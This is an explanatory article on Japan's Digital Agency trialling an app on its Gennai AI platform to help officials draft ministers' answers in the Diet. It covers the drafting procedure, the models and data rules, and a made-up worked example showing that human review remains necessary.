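# Japan's trial of an AI app for drafting parliamentary answers

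## What happened, and how does a question in Japan's parliament get its answer?

On 30 October 2026 Japan's Digital Agency, which builds shared digital systems for the ministries, began offering officials a prototype app that helps them draft ministers' answers to questions in the Diet, Japan's parliament. The news agency Jiji Press reported the launch on 2 November in *AI App Aids Japan Govt Workers to Draft Parliamentary Answers* (2026). The app runs on Gennai, the government's internal generative AI platform, which is open to about 180,000 government workers. Officials are trying the prototype on real questions during the extraordinary session, which the cabinet calls when it needs an extra sitting. *国会答弁の原案、AIが作成支援 デジタル庁が源内で試行開始 来年1月の通常国会で本格提供* (2026), from the Japanese news site 日本時事新聞, reports that the session opened on 5 October and lasts 69 days, which takes it to 12 December. The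 agency plans to improve the app afterwards and start full service in January 2027 with the ordinary session, the main sitting of the year.

The Diet has a lower and an upper house. Much of the detailed questioning in both takes place in committees, smaller groups of lawmakers who examine bills and policy before the full house votes. A lawmaker asks a minister questions aloud, and the minister answers on the spot with the help of a text that officials wrote beforehand, often late at night.

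For example, the Ministry of Justice prepared answer sheets for a meeting of the lower house's judicial affairs committee on 14 April 2026 (法務省, 2026). Chinami Nishimura, of the opposition Centrist Reform Alliance, intended to ask the justice minister about unfilled posts for assistant judges, the junior rank of Japan's career judges.

### From notice to answer

A lawmaker first gives a question notice (*shitsumon tsukoku*), advance word of what the questions will be about and which ministries should attend. The land ministry (国土交通省) describes the notice's route in a glossary of Diet terms for its staff, *国会関係用語集* (2019). The lawmaker informs the committee's secretariat, whose staff work for the house, not the government. The secretariat tells the ministry's liaison room at the Diet, which tells the general affairs division of the minister's secretariat, which emails the bureaus. Sometimes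 a lawmaker's office contacts a ministry directly, but only word from the committee's secretariat counts as the official notice. Most lawmakers also supply a short written outline of their questions, but they don't have to, and some notices are purely oral. For questions in the full house, ministries get the whole text.

How early the notice must come is disputed. In 1999 the parties agreed on noon two days before the meeting, as a general principle, and the land ministry's glossary still gave that rule twenty years later. A November 2025 memo from the opposition Constitutional Democratic Party (立憲民主党), *「衆議院における『質問通告』の期限について」メモ*, calls this a mistake. Party managers had replaced the rule in 2014 with a promise to give notice promptly, because committees often decide to meet only the day before. The party seems to be right about the wording of the agreements, since the lower house's steering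 committee confirmed the looser version in 2023 and again in 2025. Officials therefore can't count on knowing the questions by any fixed time.

A notice can be very short, and a phrase such as "the vacancies among assistant judges" leaves open what the lawmaker will ask. So officials hold a question briefing (*shitsumon-tori*), in which they ask the lawmaker or the lawmaker's staff what lies behind each question, in what order the questions will come and who is supposed to answer. The Cabinet Bureau of Personnel Affairs (内閣人事局), which manages the civil service, reported how officials did this in *令和７年国会対応業務に関する調査 結果* (2025). Of 1,181 notices that had arrived by two days before the committee met, 882 led to a meeting in person and 84 to one online, while officials dealt with the other 215 in some other way, such as by telephone. If a lawmaker offers no briefing, as some don't, officials have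 to work from the outline.

The bureau charted the next stage in an earlier survey, 内閣人事局's *国会に関する業務の調査（調査結果）* (2016). The official who attended the briefing registers each question with the ministry's "control tower", typically the general affairs division of the minister's secretariat. The control tower lists all the questions in a table and assigns each to a division. Until it has finished, any division that might receive a question keeps staff waiting at their desks.

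Divisions do not always accept the questions assigned to them. Of the 17 ministries and agencies in the bureau's third survey, 内閣人事局's *国会に関する業務の調査・第３回目（調査結果）* (2018), 12 had set a deadline for objections and let the control tower impose a decision if a dispute was unresolved an hour after the table was circulated. Questions to the prime minister instead go to an office of the Cabinet Secretariat inside the Diet building, which divides them among the ministries and collects their drafts.

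Nishimura's questions went to the Justice Ministry's judicial system department. In 15 of those 17 organisations, the drafters agree on the line of the answer with a senior official, such as the bureau chief, before they start writing, so much of the content is settled in conversation.

The next step is to search for past answers and for the laws and figures that support the new one. In the Digital Agency's *Investigation and analysis of parliamentary answers* (2026), a guide to Gennai's older search app, an agency official explains that keyword searches of the minutes are slow because one term returns too many results and another too few, so the searcher has to keep trying new ones under time pressure.

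The first draft goes onto a sheet with a fairly standard layout. Nishimura's begins with the committee, the date, the lawmaker's name and party, and a mark showing that the minister is to answer. The two-line question comes next, followed by a draft answer of a few short paragraphs and the reference material: a table of vacancies since 2021 (169 of 842 posts were empty in 2024), a committee resolution of April 2025 and two earlier ministers' answers. The last line gives the responsible division director and telephone numbers. In the 2016 survey, each question took an average of one writer, 0.9 of an assistant for tasks such as preparing reference papers, and 0.9 of a person for jobs like copying and delivery, so less than half of the staffing went to writing.

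If a question touches on the work of other divisions or ministries, the drafters must get their agreement on the wording. Executives of the bureau check the text, and the control tower and the minister's secretaries clear it before officials brief the minister. In the best-known recent briefing, which was an extreme case, Prime Minister Sanae Takaichi began a study session at around 3 a.m. on 7 November 2025, with all her secretaries present, to prepare for her first budget committee as prime minister later that day. Jiji Press' *Japan PM Takaichi Holds Unusual 3 A.M. Study Session* (2025) notes that earlier prime ministers had also met their staff early in the morning, though hardly ever before dawn.

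In the committee room the minister need not answer everything. A senior official, usually a bureau chief or someone a little below, can take detailed or technical questions if the questioner consents and the committee votes to allow it. The Justice Ministry prepared one such sheet for the same meeting in April: another lawmaker wanted to know whether the law should set only an upper limit on the number of court staff and leave the exact figures to the Supreme Court's rules. Length matters too. In most committees the answer uses up the questioner's allotted time, so a minister who talks at length leaves room for fewer questions. (The upper house's budget committee stops the clock during answers.)

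The lawmaker can respond to the minister's first answer with a follow-up question (*sara-toi*) that was not in the notice, so officials try to guess these questions and prepare for them. In the draft, the minister declines to comment on the vacancies. An obvious follow-up is whether they are related to the falling number of people who want to become lawyers and judges. The reference material on Nishimura's sheet helps officials prepare for this, because it includes an exchange from March 2023 in which a lawmaker asked an earlier justice minister almost exactly that question.

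### Why officials keep to past answers

The sheets from April 2026 contain very little new language. On the vacancies, the draft has the minister decline to give a view because hiring assistant judges is the Supreme Court's business and the courts are independent. Justice Minister Saito declined on much the same ground in March 2023. The minister would then say that the courts are expected to recruit suitable people in light of demand, in words close to those Justice Minister Iwaki used in March 2016. Nishimura's second question concerned court staffing in general, and the draft answer repeats nearly word for word one that Justice Minister Koizumi gave in November 2023. The sheet on the upper limit for court staff follows answers that officials gave in 2019 and 2023.

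The Digital Agency says officials go through old minutes so that a new answer does not contradict an earlier one. A contradiction would be easy to find, because the minutes are in a full-text database, to which the National Diet Library's *Treaties, Resolutions, Petitions, and Statements of Questions / Written Answers* directs the public. A lawmaker can compare two answers and ask which of them is the government's position. Even a harmless change of wording can raise the question of whether policy has changed, so a ministry that has changed nothing is safest repeating its old wording.

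Reusing past answers makes the work look well suited to a machine that searches and rewrites. It also creates a risk that old wording can stay in use after the facts behind it have changed. The Justice Ministry reused its wording in April but added recent vacancy figures, and somebody had to judge whether the wording still fitted the figures. Each new answer then enters the minutes, where the next drafter can reuse it.

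### Written questions

Lawmakers can also question the government in writing, and the replies have a different standing. A member of either house submits a question to the presiding officer, who approves it and sends it to the cabinet. The cabinet then has seven days to respond. 内閣官房 (2021), the Cabinet Secretariat, says it forwards the question to the ministries concerned, they draft a reply, the cabinet adopts the final text at a meeting, and the prime minister sends it to the presiding officer. For one question that touched several fields, the Secretariat wrote the draft itself, consulted the ministries of justice, foreign affairs, finance and health, and had the Cabinet Legislation Bureau, the government's legal adviser, examine the text.

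A written reply is therefore the position of the whole cabinet, and nobody can soften or explain it right afterwards, as a minister can in committee. The questions can still be narrow. One in 2026 concerned the political neutrality of a serving military officer who had sung the national anthem at a convention of the ruling Liberal Democratic Party.

Written questions are few compared with oral ones. During the special session that ended in July 2026, lawmakers submitted 42 written questions in the lower house and 112 in the upper, according to Jiji Press' *Written Questions to Govt Down 90 Pct in Japan Lower House* (2026). The lower house alone had 352 in the ordinary session of 2025, before many opposition members lost their seats in the February 2026 election. By comparison, the personnel bureau's 2016 figure shows that the average ministry prepared 49 oral answers on the day before a committee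 meeting. To save much drafting time, a tool would have to help mainly with oral questions.

### Language models, retrieval and hallucination

A **language model** is an AI system that produces text by predicting what comes next, after training on very large amounts of text. It can easily imitate the style of a Diet answer, but a fluent answer can still include a statement the minister never made or a rule that doesn't exist.

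**Retrieval** means finding relevant documents and giving them to the language model, so that it writes from them and relies less on its training data. The Digital Agency demonstrates this on the older search app by asking whether a baby needs a photograph for a My Number Card, the national identity card. The app turns the question into several search terms, adding "under 1 year old" to "baby", then finds the matching exchanges in the minutes and summarises them. According to the summary, only children under one can do without a photograph.

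A **hallucination** is a false or unsupported statement that a language model presents as fact. If the model had written that the exemption lasts until the age of three, the sentence would have looked as authoritative as the correct one, and an official who did not open the minutes would have had no reason to doubt it.

Retrieval lowers this risk because it gives the model the relevant text and lets a person check the draft against it. But the search can miss the newest answer, and the model can misstate a document it was given. In a case study written with AI assistance, Apolitical, a website for public servants, calls retrieval the feature that makes Gennai's output reliable enough to use. The Digital Agency is more cautious. 日本時事新聞 reports that the agency does not guarantee the accuracy of its drafting app's output and tells officials to compare every draft with the source documents before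 using it.

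## What is Gennai, and what did it already do for parliamentary work?

Gennai is a set of AI tools that Japanese officials use at work through a web browser. They can chat with a language model or choose from more than 40 apps, most of which the Digital Agency's staff wrote. The name comes from "generative AI", according to *Government AI GENAI*, the agency's official overview of the platform.

Most of the apps do ordinary office work. *源内で提供されるAIアプリ一覧* (デジタル庁, 2026), the Digital Agency's list from 20 February 2026, includes apps that translate, summarise, transcribe recordings and suggest Excel formulas. One converts what Japanese office workers call "god Excel", spreadsheets laid out for the printed page, into tables that a computer can analyse. A smaller group is specific to government, including apps that help with legal research, find subsidies and correct text to the official style,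 as well as the search app for past Diet answers.

### From one agency to 180,000 officials

The Digital Agency opened Gennai to its own staff, about 1,200 people, in May 2025. By the end of July, 717 of them had tried the most popular app at least once, and デジタル庁 (2025) reported high demand for chat and writing help.

Nineteen ministries and agencies began a trial in January 2026. It involved a few hundred people in all, according to AiSeek's *「源内」、全府省庁約18万人を対象に大規模実証へ* (2026), an article on a news summary site. Prime Minister Takaichi had already instructed ministers in December 2025 to make Gennai available to more than 100,000 officials from May 2026.

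The agency just about managed it, as about 100,000 people had access on 29 May 2026. デジタル庁's *ガバメントAI源内の展開状況* (2026) gives this figure and shows when organisations joined. The agriculture and environment ministries and the National Police Agency had access by the end of March. The Justice Ministry followed in April, the month it prepared the answers on assistant judges. The finance, foreign and land ministries and the secretariat of the lower house joined in May. Another 80,000 people, including staff of the defence, education, health and economy ministries, had to wait until June or later.

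Gennai is open to about 180,000 people in 39 organisations, including everyone at the ministries' headquarters and some staff in regional offices. That is roughly three in ten of Japan's national public servants, who number about 590,000 including soldiers, judges and Diet staff.

The figure of 180,000 is the number of people with access to Gennai, not the number who use it, although official texts sometimes blur the two. For example, the AI plan that the cabinet adopted in July 2026 refers to AI use by 180,000 officials. AiSeek's *源内の回答者71.7％が満足、週平均約1.83時間の短縮効果を推計* (2026) reports that nearly a third of the 6,439 respondents to the agency's first user survey hardly or never used the platform.

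Gennai is still in a trial that runs to March 2027. A supplementary budget of 4.4 billion yen pays for the trial, including user support, data collection and the drafting app. Regular use starts in April 2027, when the fiscal year begins, and each ministry that wants Gennai will then have to pay for it from its own budget. An ordinary session of the Diet lasts 150 days from January, so the change in funding will come in the middle of the first session for which the agency plans to offer the full drafting app.

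### Which models it runs

Gennai has no language model of its own. It passes an official's request to models from other companies, and in the chat app the official chooses which. The February 2026 list offered four: Nova Lite from Amazon, and Claude Haiku 4.5, Sonnet 4.5 and Sonnet 4.6 from Anthropic, another American company. By August the agency had replaced Sonnet 4.5 with the larger Claude Opus 4.8, according to デジタル庁's *政府内における生成AI「源内」の活用について* (2026), a presentation to a panel on the future of the civil service. That is the newest dated list. (A presentation from September repeats an older one, marked March.)

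OpenAI is not on these lists, which is a little surprising. The Japan Times reported in October 2025 that the agency would give its employees OpenAI's tools and was considering developing with the company an app for administrative work.

The chat app therefore depends entirely on American models, and the government wants Japanese ones as well. Since December 2025 officials have been able to use one, PLaMo Translate, to translate between Japanese and English. The Tokyo company Preferred Networks designed and trained it in Japan without building on a foreign model.

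The agency held a competition to choose Japanese models for general work. デジタル庁's *ガバメントAI（源内）で用いる国産の大規模言語モデル（LLM）の選定結果* (2026) describes the terms. Companies and research institutes had until the end of January 2026 to apply with a model developed in Japan. They had to offer it free until March 2027, supply test results comparing it with the leading foreign models, and show that they had gathered their training data lawfully.

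The agency also tested each applicant's model online. It asked 50 questions the company had never seen, randomly selected for each company, and watched the answers appear. One sample question asks for the main contents of the "Tokyo Digital Security Treaty" of 2018. No such treaty exists, and a good model should point this out instead of inventing its contents. Other samples ask about appeals against administrative decisions, the grammar of a famously awkward Japanese sentence about an elephant's trunk, and the historical significance of the Meiji Restoration of 1868. The treaty question is the closest to Diet work, since a false premise in a lawmaker's question could lead a model into the same mistake. The 50 questions can only weed out poor models, not show which model would write the best answer for a minister.

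The agency announced its choice on 6 March 2026. It picked seven models, according to *Japan's Digital Agency Selects 7 Domestic LLMs for Government AI Platform*, an article on a website about AI tools. By the end of May it had contracts for five:

- tsuzumi 2, from NTT Data
- Sarashina3 mini, from SoftBank
- cotomi v3, from NEC
- Takane 32B, from Fujitsu
- PLaMo 2.0 Prime, from Preferred Networks

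The agency's presentations list the five but don't explain what happened to the other two. The agency announced the start of trial use on 10 July. The trial runs on a Japanese company's cloud service, and some of the ministries are to test how well each model suits their work. The agency promised to summarise the results in the winter. It also planned to invite applications in November for models that it would pay for from fiscal 2027.

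Officials already have Claude, but Hisashi Matsumoto, the digital minister, argued in December 2025 that government needs models that fit Japanese vocabulary and expressions and respect Japanese culture and values. He may be partly right about official prose, which has its own conventions. His argument seems weaker for Diet answers, because retrieval can give any competent model the ministry's own past wording to work from. The trial can test his claim.

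Dependence on foreign suppliers is a better reason. The government's digital plan of July 2026 introduces "AI sovereignty", meaning that Japan should be able to make its own choices about AI, replace one supplier with another and keep working if somebody cuts off its access. The plan foresees a system that could switch to a substitute model if a provider left the market or had an outage, which could delay officials with answers due by morning.

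The government also wants to help Japan's AI industry, by giving it a steady customer and feedback from real administrative work. This doesn't sit entirely comfortably with another of the agency's principles. デジタル庁's *政府内における生成AI「源内」の活用について* (2026), the September presentation, says that the agency selects models on performance, wherever they come from. If the Japanese models do worse in the trial, it will have to decide how much performance it is willing to give up for independence.

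### What officials may enter, and where it goes

Japan's government grades information by confidentiality. Level 3 covers documents that officials must handle as secrets, level 2 covers less sensitive information that the government could probably still withhold from a public request, and level 1 covers the rest. Gennai accepts information up to level 2, which probably includes a lawmaker's outline of questions or an answer that the minister has not yet given. A tool restricted to public information could search the Diet minutes but could hardly help officials draft a new answer.

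Level 2 is the upper limit, and within it each ministry decides what its staff may enter and on what conditions. An official in one ministry may therefore be able to paste in a document that another ministry prohibits. The ministries' rules must follow デジタル庁's *行政の進化と革新のための生成AIの調達・利活用に係るガイドライン* (2026), a binding government-wide guideline that dates from May 2025 and was last revised in June 2026.

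According to the September presentation, Gennai runs on Government Cloud, the cloud service the ministries share. The models process data in Japan, and the platform stores officials' working data there. The agency's contracts forbid using officials' inputs or the models' outputs to train or improve a model. So a ministry can use Claude without sending its drafts abroad, though it still depends on Anthropic to supply the model.

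A ministry can also use the parts of Gennai that the agency has published as open-source software to run its own version, in its own environment and on its own responsibility. The agency's assurances about its own service wouldn't automatically cover that version.

Gennai also has a growing collection of reference material to search. The agency has bought issues of the official gazette, where the government publishes laws and notices, dating back to May 1947. It is also collecting other documents, which it estimates at more than 18 million pages.

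Much less is known about whether a ministry must keep an official's request to Gennai and the draft it returns as public records. *政府職員18万人の生成AI「源内」、AIエージェント環境の提供を開始 安全ルール「源内基準」を公表* (春夏冬, 2026) reports that the first chapter of the standards the agency published in October 2026 covers the treatment of AI output as administrative documents, but it does not give the rule itself.

Japan's public records law covers documents that officials create or receive in their work and that their organisation holds for shared use. A draft that goes round a ministry for clearance would seem to meet this test whether a person or a model wrote it, but a request that one official typed and never showed to anyone might not. That could matter later, because the request may be the only evidence of what the official asked the model to stress or leave out. The October standards also require audit trails that nobody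 can alter, but these are meant to keep the system secure, and a ministry might not treat them as public records or release them.

### The agent tools of October 2026

The same standards came out on 20 October alongside new tools for AI agents, systems that carry out a task in many steps with little supervision. The agency began to introduce Agent Chat that day. An official describes a job in ordinary language, and the agent searches the web, reads files and produces a finished document. GENAI Workbench, a more powerful tool that also lets officials build and run their own small programs, should follow by about December.

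In both tools, officials can write "skills", which are instructions that set out the steps for a piece of work, the sources to consult, the criteria and the exceptions. The agency wants ministries to share them. Its August presentation sorts future skills into 24 categories, including Diet affairs, with examples such as drafting answers, preparing replies to written questions and checking a text against past answers. Officials may therefore end up producing Diet answers with agents they build themselves as well as with the drafting app, in which case counts of app use would understate how much AI contributes.

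The standards require officials to check important facts in original sources and to verify calculations by some other means. They forbid copying unchecked output into official documents and using AI services that the organisation hasn't approved. Anyone can open Agent Chat after agreeing to a pop-up notice. To use the Workbench, officials must first show that they understand AI well enough, and an administrator must confirm them as users.

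### The search app and the baby's photo

In fiscal 2023, two years before Gennai opened, the Digital Agency ran technical tests of how the administration could use generative AI appropriately. During Gennai's first year, the agency developed the search app in-house after an employee asked for a quicker way to prepare draft Diet answers.

Until then, officials had relied on the National Diet Library's database of minutes, which finds the exact words the user enters. That works well if the official knows how earlier speakers phrased things, but badly if the question is in everyday language and the minutes are not.

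For example, one Digital Agency question is whether a baby needs a photograph for a My Number Card. A search of the minutes for the everyday word for "baby" would miss a minister's remarks that mentioned only children "under 1 year old".

The app first has a language model pull keywords from the question. The model keeps the card and the photo as keywords and adds "under 1 year old", which the official didn't type and might not have thought of. This is the keyword that matters here, because the rule depends on the child's age.

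The app then searches the minutes using different combinations of the keywords. One search might look for the card together with "photo" and "under 1 year old", and another might drop a term or use a different word for the child.

The app then ranks the exchanges it has found by relevance and gives each a percentage, such as 90%. The percentage measures how closely an exchange fits the question, not how likely its answer is to still be correct. An exchange from before the exemption for babies existed could fit the question just as well as a recent one, so the official still has to check the dates.

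The summary comes last and, in this example, describes the exemption for children under one. The official can check it against the listed exchanges and, if it is accurate, use it in the draft. The app does not write the minister's answer, and it does not decide whether the minister should mention the exemption or how to explain it to a lawmaker who thinks the age limit is too low.

In the agency's other, much broader example, an official asks about the main recent issues in civil service reform. The app searches for terms such as officials' pay and personnel evaluation, and its summary lists staff recruitment, reform of the pay system, and long working hours. Some officials use the app this way to plan policy, since discussion of such a subject is scattered across many committees.

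The result for civil service reform is harder to check than the one for the baby's photo, which a single clear exchange in the minutes can settle. The summary could leave out an important issue even if every issue it lists is genuine, and an official who didn't already know the subject would have no easy way to notice. The agency says the app greatly reduces research time and that people who try it won't want to go back to their usual search, but it gives no measurements for either claim.

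The app is also limited because its source, the Diet minutes, records only what people said, and leaves out the background papers on an answer sheet and the replies officials prepared for follow-up questions nobody asked.

### From searching to drafting

In March 2026 the agency added what it calls a skill set for Diet answers, a guide that groups Gennai's existing apps by task so that an official with a question to answer can see which one to open. It has little to do with the skills used by AI agents. The search app had already saved work on searching, and the agency expected the guide to save work on analysis.

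Two more apps that draw on past Diet answers appeared on Gennai between February and the end of May. One shows how Diet answers, laws and other official documents use a given word or expression. The other writes a report that is already close to the background section of an answer sheet. The report traces the history of a policy or law through past answers, amendments and advisory council reports, cites its sources and gives a confidence level for each finding.

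On 3 April 2026 Matsumoto told the upper house's budget committee that the government would use AI to help draft the answers themselves. He was responding to a question from Masaaki Waki, a ruling-party lawmaker. Matsumoto said that the government should take the lead in using AI to address staff shortages, and added, "I want to be among the first to use it." Jiji Press' *Japan Govt to Use AI to Help Draft Parliamentary Responses* reports that the aim is to reduce the burden on officials.

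The plan predated the announcement, as the app list of 20 February already included a tool for generating draft answers, with development due in the coming fiscal year. デジタル庁's *今後のガバメントAI 源内 の展開* (2026), from 6 March, said the tool would analyse the question, look for supporting material, write a draft and check it for contradictions, and a person would make the final decision. The supplementary budget included funding for the work, which was to begin in April. By August the agency was aiming to start a trial around October, and it met that target.

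## What does the drafting app do at each step?

On launch day, the Digital Agency (デジタル庁) published slides that present the drafting app's functions in the order officials normally follow to prepare an answer, and 日本時事新聞 summarised them. Officials could already do some of these steps with separate tools, such as the search app, but the drafting app puts the whole sequence on one screen.

The example below follows a question through that sequence. Everything in it is made up, including the subsidy, the figures and the app's output, and the real output may look different.

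Suppose that the land ministry, which is also responsible for public transport, pays towns part of the cost of putting up shade at bus stops. An opposition lawmaker on the lower house's land committee sends in this outline:

> Hardly any towns are using the subsidy for shade at bus stops. Isn't the paperwork too much for small towns? What will the minister do before next summer?

### Working out the question

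The official enters the question, and the app sorts out its main points and what the lawmaker is asking for. Here it might produce:

- Claim: hardly any towns use the subsidy.
- Question 1: Is the paperwork too much for small towns?
- Question 2: What will the minister do before next summer?

This step is almost trivial for such a short outline, but it does show that the lawmaker has made a claim as well as asking two questions. If the minister talks only about paperwork, the claim will go unchallenged.

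Real questions can be much harder to break into parts. In May 2025 Katsuo Yakura, an upper house member from the Komeito party, planned to ask the justice minister about a bill to create a database of civil court cases, which people could also use to train AI. The answer sheet from the Ministry of Justice (2025) gives his question as one long sentence. Yakura feared that AI trained on the cases could produce biased judgments and misreadings, that these could spread on social media, and that nobody had a quick way to stop them. The actual question, whether the ministry is considering countermeasures, comes at the end of the sentence. A useful analysis would separate the fears, since the ministry might have a remedy for one and not for another.

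The next function prepares the official for the question briefing by listing what to check about the purpose and background of the question. For the bus stops, the list might be:

- Does "hardly any" refer to the number of towns or to the money they have received?
- Has a particular town complained about the paperwork?
- Does the lawmaker want simpler forms, more money or a later deadline?

The official takes the list to the briefing. The lawmaker's staff explain that a mayor gave up on applying because the ministry demands a surveyor's drawing of every bus stop. The lawmaker doesn't much care how many towns have applied and wants the ministry to stop requiring the drawing.

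Jiji Press reports in *AI App Aids Japan Govt Workers to Draft Parliamentary Answers* that the app helps officials better understand the intent behind lawmakers' questions in advance. This seems to refer to the analysis and the list. A language model can guess a motive from the wording, but nothing in this outline suggests a surveyor's drawing, and the official learned of it by asking. The list makes the official less likely to forget to ask, which probably helps most when the official is junior or the subject is new. If the lawmaker offers no briefing, the items on the list stay unresolved, and the official has to prepare for several possible meanings.

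Neither news report explains how officials enter the results of the briefing into the app. They may have to add the results to the question by hand. If they don't add them, the app will keep using an outline that leaves out the drawing.

### Searching the document library

Officials add past answers, prepared question-and-answer sets and other papers to the document library themselves, and the drafting app searches, analyses and organises them. The prepared sets are an important addition because the search app covers only the minutes.

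In the example, the official's division has registered three documents that bear on the question.

| Document | Relevant content |
|---|---|
| Minister's answer in committee, March | The ministry will consider improvements in light of how towns use the subsidy |
| Prepared answers, August | 187 towns have applied, and each application needs nine attachments |
| Notice to towns, September | The ministry has cut the number of attachments from nine to six |

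The app might organise the documents like this: in March the minister promised to consider improvements, by August 187 towns had applied, and in September the ministry reduced the attachments from nine to six. The summary is decent and in the right order, but it leaves out whether the surveyor's drawing is one of the three attachments the ministry dropped. The list of attachments is in an annex to the notice, and nobody registered the annex. The official finds it on a shared drive and sees that towns still have to supply the drawing.

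Gennai's limit of confidentiality level 2 also applies to the library. The bus stop documents should easily fall within it, but for a draft about a trade negotiation, the papers that explain the government's position may be level 3 and have to stay out. CDO Magazine, a trade publication for data executives, describes Gennai as authorised to access certain highly confidential data, which seems to overstate what officials may put into it.

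Jiji Press reports that the drafts draw on past government answers and the minutes of Diet deliberations, while 日本時事新聞 mentions only the library of documents that officials register. It is unclear whether the app searches all the minutes itself, as the search app does, or only the exchanges that somebody has loaded. This would make little difference to a division with years of registered answers, but a new division with an almost empty library would get much weaker drafts if the app could not search the minutes directly.

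The two reports also do not explain who shares a library. If each division has its own, many officials will have to register the same papers. If a whole ministry or the whole government shares one, a drafter could see how others have answered, but some divisions might not want colleagues elsewhere to read answers that their minister never gave.

Officials can also keep using Gennai's other tools alongside the drafting app. One searches shorthand data from broadcasts of Diet debates, which could help if the minister said something about bus stops that morning and nobody had added it to the library yet.

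### Setting the style and generating drafts

Officials can register an "answer policy", which covers how the app writes the draft, not what the government will say. They can store different policies according to the answerer's post and organisation, the committee, and how detailed the answer should be.

For the bus stops, the division might store one policy for the minister in the land committee that calls for a short answer about the subsidy's purpose and the ministry's general direction. It could store another for the bureau chief, who may have to answer a technical question in the same meeting. With that policy, the app might add the number of applications and explain each attachment. The policy could also depend on the committee, since members of the budget committee may care more about the subsidy's cost than about how towns apply for it.

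Jiji Press also describes a setting that adjusts the writing style for different purposes. A "policy explanation" mode makes the direction of policy clear, and a "political judgment" mode reflects political considerations. It isn't clear whether these modes are part of the answer policy or a separate choice.

The app then generates the drafts, several at once if the official wants to compare them. According to Jiji Press this takes minutes. In "policy explanation" mode, the draft for the minister might read:

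> The subsidy helps towns provide shade at bus stops, and 187 towns have applied for it. In September the ministry cut the number of attachments from nine to six to make applying easier. We will continue to explain the subsidy to towns and consider improvements in light of how they use it.

In "political judgment" mode, it might read:

> I take seriously the point that small towns find the paperwork hard. People are waiting for buses in dangerous heat. The ministry has already cut the number of attachments, and I will simplify the procedure further before next summer.

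The app could write both drafts from the same three documents. The minister could give the "policy explanation" answer without anyone in the ministry deciding anything new. The other draft is warmer and responds to the question about next summer, but it does so with a promise that appears in none of the documents. Real drafts in this mode may be more careful. Still, tone and substance are hard to separate in a minister's answer, and a request for a more political style could easily change what the government commits itself to. (Whether an app should offer such a mode at all is partly a question of responsibility, which comes later.)

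The Justice Ministry's sheet for Yakura shows that much of this judgment lies in deciding what to leave out. In the draft answer, the minister stresses that the database must be accurate and unbiased, calls false output a general risk of AI, and promises to watch how people use the database and educate them. Officials are more direct in a reference note underneath, where they explain that the organisation running the database could end its contract with a user who misused it, but admit that this is in some respects hard to call a quick remedy. That admission is the closest the sheet comes to addressing Yakura's worry about speed, and officials kept it out of the minister's answer. An app given the same documents might include the admission in the answer or leave it out, and a person would have to notice which it had done.

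Officials edit the drafts in the app. In the bus stop example, the official starts from the "political judgment" draft because the minister wants to sound sympathetic. A colleague has just sent newer figures, so the official adds that 212 towns have applied. The official leaves the promise in for now because the lawmaker asked about next summer and the draft needs some reply to that.

### Follow-up questions and contradictions

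The app next proposes follow-up questions that the lawmaker might ask. For the edited draft, these might be:

- Which attachments did the ministry drop?
- How exactly will the minister simplify the procedure?
- Why did the ministry wait until September to reduce the paperwork?

These suggestions are reasonable, and the question about how the minister will simplify the procedure is awkward because nobody in the ministry knows. But they leave out the most likely follow-up, about the surveyor's drawing, which the lawmaker will almost certainly ask. The app has no basis for suggesting it unless the official has entered what the staff explained at the briefing.

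CDO Magazine expected Gennai to suggest answers to follow-up questions as well. 日本時事新聞 mentions a function that proposes the questions, but not one that answers them. An official could presumably enter a proposed follow-up as a new question and have the app draft a reply, but would then have to check that reply too.

The contradiction check compares the draft with the reference material and past answers. In the example it might flag two passages:

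- The draft gives 212 towns, but the prepared answers from August give 187.
- The draft promises to simplify the procedure before next summer, but in March the minister promised only to consider improvements.

The difference in the figures is harmless, because more towns have applied since August. But the promise is a problem, because if the minister read it out, the government would have a new commitment with a deadline, and officials in several divisions would have to work out how to meet it.

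A comparison can show that two texts differ, but the official has to find out why. Sometimes the draft is right and the older document is out of date, or the government has changed its position and wants a different answer. The check could also miss an error that the draft shares with its sources. For example, if nobody had registered the September notice, a draft that still mentioned nine attachments would match the August answers.

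### Export, agreement and approval

The official can export the finished draft as a Word file, which is convenient because other people then have to read and edit it. 日本時事新聞 doesn't mention whether the file follows the layout of a ministry's answer sheets. If it doesn't, the official will have to paste the text into the usual template.

In its slides, the agency explicitly leaves two steps to officials: agreeing on the draft with the other ministries concerned, and deciding on the final text within their own ministry.

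In the bus stop example, both steps change the answer. The official shows the promise to the bureau chief, who won't accept a deadline but is willing to reconsider the surveyor's drawing. The finance ministry worries that "simplify the procedure" could sound like an offer to fund more applications. The internal affairs ministry, which deals with local government, has no objection. After a few calls the officials settle on this:

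> I take seriously the point that small towns find the paperwork hard. So far 212 towns have applied. The ministry has cut the number of attachments from nine to six, and it will now review whether it needs a surveyor's drawing.

The promise to review the drawing addresses what the lawmaker wanted, and it came from the briefing and the conversation with the bureau chief. The example was designed to show this. On a routine question with a settled answer, the ministry might approve the app's draft almost unchanged.

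The app's reported functions also don't include choosing which division should take a question, settling a dispute between two divisions that each think it belongs to the other, or briefing the minister. Officials remain responsible for making policy judgments, working out the government's view and deciding the content of the answer. News On Japan's *Japan Introduces AI to Reduce Civil Servants' Workloads*, which draws on a Kyodo report, also reports that the agency stressed it will not delegate judgment to AI.

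The agency says the app finds and organises material and helps with the first draft. It hopes officials will use the time they save to think about the purpose of the question and the background to the policy. But the app's work isn't purely clerical. By the time the bureau chief sees a draft, the app may have picked out the part of the question that looks most important, selected which documents to put forward and produced the first wording. The bureau chief can change any of this, but must first notice a problem.

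### Putting the answer back

Officials can add a finished answer to the document library as a past answer or as part of a prepared question-and-answer set. The next person with a question about bus stops can then work from it, and the contradiction check can compare later drafts with it. Over time, this could give a division a much better library without a separate project to collect documents.

It matters which version goes back, because colleagues can edit the exported Word file while the copy in the app may still contain the promise about next summer. If the official returns that copy by mistake, the next contradiction check could treat a promise that nobody made as the ministry's earlier position. The approved text would be better, but it too can differ from what the minister said in the committee room. A careful division would probably store the approved text, mark the date, and add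 the minister's words once the minutes appear. Neither news report describes a rule on which version to return.

### What the agency has not made public

The Digital Agency does not seem to have said which language model writes the drafts. Its February 2026 app list names the models that officials can choose in the chat app, but the drafting app could use one of those, another model, or different models for different steps.

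The developers' instructions to the model don't appear to be public either. "Reflect political considerations" could mean that the model should show sympathy for the people affected, avoid commitments, or defend the minister against the opposition. These instructions would lead to quite different answers about the bus stops, and an official who sees only the name of the mode can't tell which of them the model is following.

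It would also help to know how the app chooses between an old document and a new one when it searches, and whether it gives a source for each sentence of a draft. With those sources, the official in the example could have seen at once that nothing supported the promise about next summer.

Some of this may change. The Digital Agency plans to develop the app from April 2026 to March 2027, so the developers will have about two months after full service begins in January to keep changing its functions and settings.

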